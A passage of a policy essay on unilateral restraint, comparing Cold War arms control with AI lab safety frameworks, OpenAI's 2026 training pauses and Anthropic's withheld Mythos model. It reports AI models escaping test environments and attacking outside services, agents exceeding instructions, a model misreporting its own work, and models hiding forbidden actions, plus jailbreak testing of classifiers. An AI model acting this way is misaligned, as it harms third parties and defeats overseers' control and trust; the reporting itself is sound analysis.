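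The speech probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and an American and British draft of the treaty already existed. Kennedy was also giving up little, since the United States had completed a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. The negotiators avoided the problem of inspection by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Both sides continued testing underground, so the treaty reduced radioactive fallout much more than it slowed the development of weapons.

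First moves can also fail to draw any response. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the pause several times, but the United States kept testing and he resumed them in February 1987.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defense. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the decision into effect, began by dropping the term "chemical and biological warfare". Separating the two categories let Nixon keep chemical weapons as a deterrent while renouncing biological ones. The memorandum also allowed research into offensive uses where defense required it.

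Large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could kill people across a wide area. But they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might spread disease to the attacker's own side. They also added little to a nuclear deterrent. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, pointed out that such weapons might be cheap enough for many countries to make, so a country that already had nuclear weapons had good reason not to show others how. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to be able to retaliate in kind, but Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, sided against them. Neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive,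 which has published documents on it. This suggests that neither considered it a great sacrifice.

The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and turned over part of its main laboratory to cancer research. The United States complied almost completely, but the Central Intelligence Agency secretly kept a few grams of shellfish toxin, which congressional investigators exposed in 1975.

At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. It had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

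The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own program. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox, many under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the American renunciation. A first move that outsiders cannot check may therefore fail to reassure a rival even when it is genuine.

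The Soviet violation weakened the Biological Weapons Convention more than it weakened the case for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet program endangered millions of people, but matching it would have given the United States little protection beyond what its nuclear weapons already provided.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In August 1991 a failed coup against Gorbachev raised fears about who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. The latest treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate and did not cover these smaller ones. President George H. W. Bush decided not to wait for another treaty. On September 27 he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also remove short-range weapons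 from its ships, take its bombers off alert and cancel several missile programs.

Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised similar cuts, a lower ceiling on long-range warheads and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

The United States gave up weapons it no longer had much use for. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and many of the shells could have reached only Germany or countries that were becoming friendly. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had earlier proposed scrapping nuclear artillery. He met resistance in the Pentagon, but it faded once the president asked for bold ideas. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of long-range warheads, and the United States also kept some nuclear bombs in Europe.

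Neither side had a right to inspect the other, so each relied on its intelligence services and on what the other reported. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and outside estimates still put its stock of short-range warheads at between one and two thousand. But the exchange removed thousands of weapons within a few years. It is the most successful of the three cases, though also the one in which the rival most wanted to cut its own arsenal.

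### When moving first was tolerable

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not all of them were present each time.

| Condition | Test moratorium | Biological weapons | 1991 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Advisers disagreed | Yes, for a nuclear power | Yes, for most of the weapons |
| Deterrent kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to reverse | Yes, with some delay | No | Only for weapons kept in storage |
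| Visible compliance | Not for smaller underground tests | Mostly on the American side | In part |

The retained deterrent is the only factor that appears in every column. McDonnell gives more weight to other conditions. He finds that nuclear cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. But he studied arrangements that needed both sides to take part. A state that moves first must also consider what happens if nobody follows, which is when its remaining weapons matter most.

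Frontier AI as a whole clearly does not have low military value, since armies and intelligence agencies use the same models as businesses. A superintelligence that nobody can control fits the condition better. Nixon justified his decision partly by saying that biological weapons had potentially uncontrollable consequences, and Leahy and Alfour make much the same argument about superintelligence. The Soviet program shows that a rival may disagree and build the weapon anyway. The United States could tolerate that program in the 1970s, but it might not survive a rival's superintelligence that escaped control.

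A country that paused AI development would keep its nuclear weapons, existing models and data centers. Whether these would be enough depends on what the rival could build in the meantime. If progress is gradual, nuclear weapons would still deter an attack but would not win back lost markets or influence. If superintelligence arrived suddenly and could disable a nuclear arsenal, as some supporters of a race expect, the pausing country would have no deterrent.

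An AI pause is easier to reverse than giving up germ weapons was, since a lab that keeps its staff and chips can start training again quickly. In 1958, Dulles likewise preferred a two-year suspension to a three-year one because it would be easier to keep people in the laboratories. Lost time is harder to recover, particularly if a rival has used it for recursive self-improvement. A pause that is easy to reverse also reassures the rival less, as in the two-team model above. Osgood proposed starting with reversible steps and making larger commitments only after the rival responded.

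AI most resembles biology in how hard it is to verify compliance. Satellites can detect a large data center, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, just as a fermenter can make either vaccine or anthrax. Limits on AI could follow the 1963 test ban and cover only what outsiders can detect, which would probably mean the largest training runs. They would not cover better algorithms, much as the treaty did not cover underground tests.

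Some critics reject comparisons with weapons altogether. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, since it improves many things and is not itself a weapon. On this view, a country has no separate stock of AI that it could give up with little loss. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat AI as a general-purpose technology, but they expect its effects to spread slowly through institutions. If they are right, a country would lose less from a short pause than supporters of a race claim, but would also have less need for one.

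People who fear a loss of control object to the analogy for a different reason. Unlike a stored bomb, a superintelligence might act on its own, so its owner would have more reason to give it up unilaterally than any nuclear power ever had.

An expert cited in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties because it involves companies as well as countries. Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests with a single decision because the government owned every weapon. But private companies build the leading American models, so Washington would have to order them to stop or rely on them to hold back voluntarily.

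## Companies that promised to stop, and companies that stopped

Since 2023, the leading labs have written frontier safety frameworks that set out when they would hold back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first and made the clearest promise to pause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the relevant level.

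Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also whenever effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still some way short of the next level. If the warning proved sound and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

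Anthropic said in a footnote to its policy that better defenses against germ weapons or cyberattacks might justify a lower safety level for a model, but that the recklessness of other companies could not. The fact that competitors' models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy made one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a "clearly bad actor" such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

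Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part. The board could still amend the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

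### What became conditional in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The second list is much more demanding, and about that one Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it promises in three situations:

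| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
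| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The February version defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The first promise resembles the strategy of the leader in the two-team model above, which uses its lead to work on safety. The second resembles the strategy of a player in a stag hunt. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and a promise that depends on rivals' conduct is worth little without some way to observe that conduct.

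A revision in April partly filled the gap. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This allows a pause without requiring one, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite in an accompanying post. Its test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. Stronger models had also appeared by the time those studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, citing for example a RAND report that calls security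 against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic could not build a safeguard, that was a reason to pause, so the case for carrying on depends on a further argument about competitors. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who made the argument more bluntly and saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

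The argument assumes that other developers would not become more careful if Anthropic stopped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival under less pressure takes more precautions, but one team leaving a crowded race makes only a small difference. So Anthropic may be right that a pause would have achieved little. Its claim that a pause could make the world less safe goes further, and depends on how much its own safety research and example are worth.

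People also disagree about whether the pledge was ever unconditional. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. A critic discussing the piece on the forum LessWrong replies that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that the company could have put the condition in writing if the commitment had depended on competitors. The critic calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

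The 2023 text supports the critic's reading. It allowed amendments, but its emergency exception was for something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, not a commercial rival with weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research group, likewise describes the original as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. A rival deciding whether to trust such a pledge now knows that a company can withdraw it before having to give anything up for it.

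The policy achieved more where compliance was easy. Anthropic introduced the third level's safeguards in May 2025 and considers the burden reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. This is roughly what Osgood hoped small first steps would achieve, though the practice of writing a framework is what spread, and rivals could copy it without giving up much.

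### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind take rivals into account

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates certain dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

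Before doing this, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to prove it.

These conditions limit OpenAI, but they could still allow a large drop in its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once one badly guarded model is available, a second adds less danger. Every developer with such a clause could reason the same way, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

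The reasoning is much stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little risk. But each model that might act against its developer's wishes is a separate danger, and a rival's recklessness doesn't make it safer.

Google's rules partly reflect this difference. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called the protection of advanced models "a collective-action problem", because one company's security benefits society much less if others don't match it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company is to consider other public models' safeguards when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

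The corresponding passage on deploying models that could speed up AI research, where loss of control is a larger concern, does not count rivals' weak safeguards in Google's favor. But for both kinds of danger, Google may judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches other developers' security for comparable models.

Google makes this comparison without any of OpenAI's conditions, such as a public announcement or a duty to remain more protective than the rival. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions are met, but it promises to publish the decision, which would let others challenge it.

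### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for cybersecurity skills broke out of a controlled environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which a different unreleased model escaped its test environment, leading the company to pause it.

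The failure was partly OpenAI's own doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's investigation found evidence that training might have reinforced some of the behavior behind the attack. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) added that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

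OpenAI responded to these events and to further incidents in September by holding back several kinds of work. Much of that work involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

| What OpenAI held back | When it began | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later |
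| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | August 28 |
| Training of its most advanced models | About September 20 | No date announced with the pause |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Release cancelled |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first two measures on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended. The company had never before announced limits on training itself, according to the commentary *OpenAI paces the frontier*. Its earlier delays, including seven months for GPT-4, had applied only to releases.

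Smaller training runs and tests continued under the August measures, and safety research was the first work OpenAI moved to its newly secured systems. OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days after the announcement. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a release soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

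OpenAI reported one result that suggests its new model, Astra, behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated versions of the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July attack, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's behavior to several long-running lines of research, so the result doesn't show what a two-week pause achieved.

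OpenAI paused training again less than a month after the restart, reportedly on September 20. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by visiting government websites without authorization. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The September 20 date is less certain than the August dates because it comes from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which gives an AI-written summary of a Verge report.

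On September 28 OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors, but less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still expected to build more capable models and said that it would concentrate on their safety.

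### What the pauses cost, and who gained

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Working more safely would still require this extra computing power after any pause ended.

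There is little evidence that rivals gained. Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but in August it maintained that its existing precautions were sufficient to continue at the same pace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies' release schedules might diverge just as both were preparing to go public. This was a forecast, and a delay of a few weeks would be hard to separate from the other reasons one lab's model comes out before another's. According to Greenberg, Anthropic and Meta also had testing incidents, which they traced to weaknesses in the same outside service.

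OpenAI's decision counts against the claim that a company can never slow down alone. It held back while its main rival said it saw no need to, and it did not invoke the clause about competitors in either of its posts on the August pause. OpenAI's framework may have helped, since a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. Anthropic had made the stronger promise in 2023 but did not follow OpenAI's example.

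But OpenAI had good self-interested reasons to stop. Its models had attacked other companies, another escape could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work. When a company would bear so much of the damage from continuing, pausing can be its best choice whatever its rivals do. Self-interest gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, because the company would bear only part of the harm and may expect a rival to cause it anyway.

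The August pause was also a poor way to get other companies to follow. OpenAI announced it only after the two weeks were over, although Osgood advised announcing such steps in advance, and outsiders could do little to check it. The September pause was closer to open-ended, because it was to last until OpenAI was confident in its own safeguards rather than until a set date. But OpenAI could judge this for itself and had strong commercial reasons to become confident quickly. No frontier lab has yet tried stopping for as long as the danger lasts while its competitors pull ahead.

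## Claude Mythos Preview, a model its developer withheld from the public

A company can also keep developing its models and hold back only their release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company was concerned that releasing it could lead to a wave of cyberattacks. In the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and rated the catastrophic risks covered by that policy as low.

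### Who got access, and why

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds competing models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

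Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the owners of important software to find such flaws first. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous uses.

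On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organizations could affect more than 100 million people.

### The public version

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Glasswing partners received the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

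Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also flag harmless requests, but it found that they flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

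Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them in time. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests when the classifiers are working, so the public got most of the new model's abilities but hardly any of its added hacking skill.

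Another limit caused an outcry because it weakened the model's help with AI research without users being told. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile." Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible within two days. On June 12, a US government order against foreign access led Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

### Why withholding is not disarmament

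Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Mythos Preview but kept the model for its own use. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and the company went on to train stronger models. Anthropic saw no conflict between withholding the model and staying ahead. It argued in the announcement that the new hacking abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

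The case for withholding a model also does not depend on rivals showing restraint. Anthropic assumed that a rival would create the danger anyway and tried to use the time before that happened. Even a short delay helps if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

But withholding a model from the public gives little protection if the model acts against its developer's wishes, because it is already running inside the company. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely. It also reported rare cases in which its models had taken clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide them. Outside organizations trusted with access face the same problem. In October the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack on a software supply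 chain during an incident at the institute.

### How long the advantage lasted

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. The best public evidence on how long it actually took comes from the AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation requires a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

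The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

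Other models then caught up in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Availability | Result | Time since April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 (test published) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Public, through OpenAI | Finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts | About 3 weeks |
| July 16 (release) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Public, with open weights to follow | Finished it in 1 of 10 attempts | 14 weeks |
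| November (weights published) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three newer simulations | About 7 months |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first model to come close to Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on April 30 that it was comparable to Mythos and already generally available. Anthropic's partners may still have had the better model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulation.

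In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The institute cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

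Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did so only in part. TechInformed reported that it completed the 32-step attack once. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could be chance. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, also included other tests and found the model significantly weaker than the latest frontier models.

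The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, though neither completed the hardest simulation. Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model probably matched the withheld model within about seven months of its announcement, and about nine months after Anthropic first used it internally in February.

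The release of open weights matters more to defenders than the release of GPT-5.5, because OpenAI can still cut off its customers, while users of open weights can remove any safeguards. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks, so its users would hardly need to remove safeguards, and that each successful attack cost about $42. The useful delay was therefore closer to seven months than to three weeks, provided that OpenAI's safeguards stopped most attackers until the open weights were released.

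### How many flaws were found, and how many fixed

From what is public, the Glasswing partners seem to have used the time well. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic has not said how many flaws the partners fixed in total.

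The record for open-source software is more complete and much less encouraging. As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company said that it had probably missed some fixes and that the 90 days developers normally get before a flaw becomes public had only recently begun. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

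By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had these figures for open-source flaws of all severities found by Mythos Preview and its other models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed from those the models found, but maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Even if every fix came after the April announcement, maintainers fixed only about 90 flaws a month, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take around four years. The true pace may be faster, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix and many reports were recent. Still, an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared that same month, and fixes protect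 people only after they install them.

About five months into the project, when only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer, the security company VulnCheck made the same criticism. It blamed a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which a longer delay alone would not solve. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in software they controlled. Withholding a model therefore helps large companies with security staff more than it helps the volunteers whose software they rely on.

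### Earlier arguments about openness

OpenAI had tried something similar seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. Jack Clark, then its policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, thought such technology could be used for disinformation within a year or two. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, OpenAI called its plan a "staged release", meant to give people time to study each version before the next. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replica in August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

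GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld, turned out to be harmless, and this makes later warnings easy to dismiss. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's case is different because OpenAI was acting on a general precaution, whereas Anthropic's model could already break into widely used software. In both cases, others reproduced much of the withheld ability within months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the two-team model above, examined the wider question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. If developers share their science and code, they stay close together, and a leader that slows down for safety is more likely to lose. He thought openness about safety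 methods and goals was good, but was less sure about openness about capabilities.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview's weights and restricted its use, but it announced what the model could do and published a long account of its tests. These disclosures warned defenders and also showed rivals what was possible. The British test of GPT-5.5 soon showed that the race was close, and in the models of AI competition described above, such information does the most harm in a close race.

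### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI now restricts particular abilities while releasing its models widely. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Ordinary users get a model that may refuse requests that look like hacking. People who verify their identity, and companies that apply on behalf of their security teams, face fewer refusals when doing defensive work. A smaller group can ask for more permissive models. By June, the models OpenAI offered to vetted users included GPT-5.5-Cyber.

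This spreads the benefits faster than Glasswing first did, since a small security firm does not have to wait for an invitation. It also relies more on safeguards, because the capable model is open to the public from the start. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement with Fable 5. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

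### Objections to private gatekeeping

Some critics regard the whole episode as marketing, though a company can profit from publicity about a real danger. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. The British tests show that Mythos Preview was ahead in April at carrying out a long attack, but they did not measure how well models find unknown flaws in real software, so they don't settle whether Mythos was better at that. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. For the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report, it publishes coded fingerprints that let outsiders check later that it has not altered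 the details.

RUSI's objection concerns accountability. The institute accepts that there are good reasons to vet users and give experts more access than the public, but asks who sets the levels, "on what published criteria", and what people can do if they are refused. It adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organizations it added in June. Naming them might have helped attackers choose targets, but without the names outsiders can't judge whether the choice was fair. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

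*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies and divert money from repairing weak systems. It predicted in June that an open model with Mythos's abilities would appear within a year, and one appeared in about five months. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

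Glasswing paid for some repairs, and the public waited only nine weeks for Fable 5. But the restriction on the model's hacking abilities has outlasted the emergency that justified it. Anthropic's October program also covers its future models, and the company still decides who qualifies.

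## Two US government decisions about who may use Claude

In 2026 the US government twice overruled Anthropic's decisions about who could use Claude and for what. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest models. Officials wanted the military to be freer to use an American advantage and foreigners to have less access to it.

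### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

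These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

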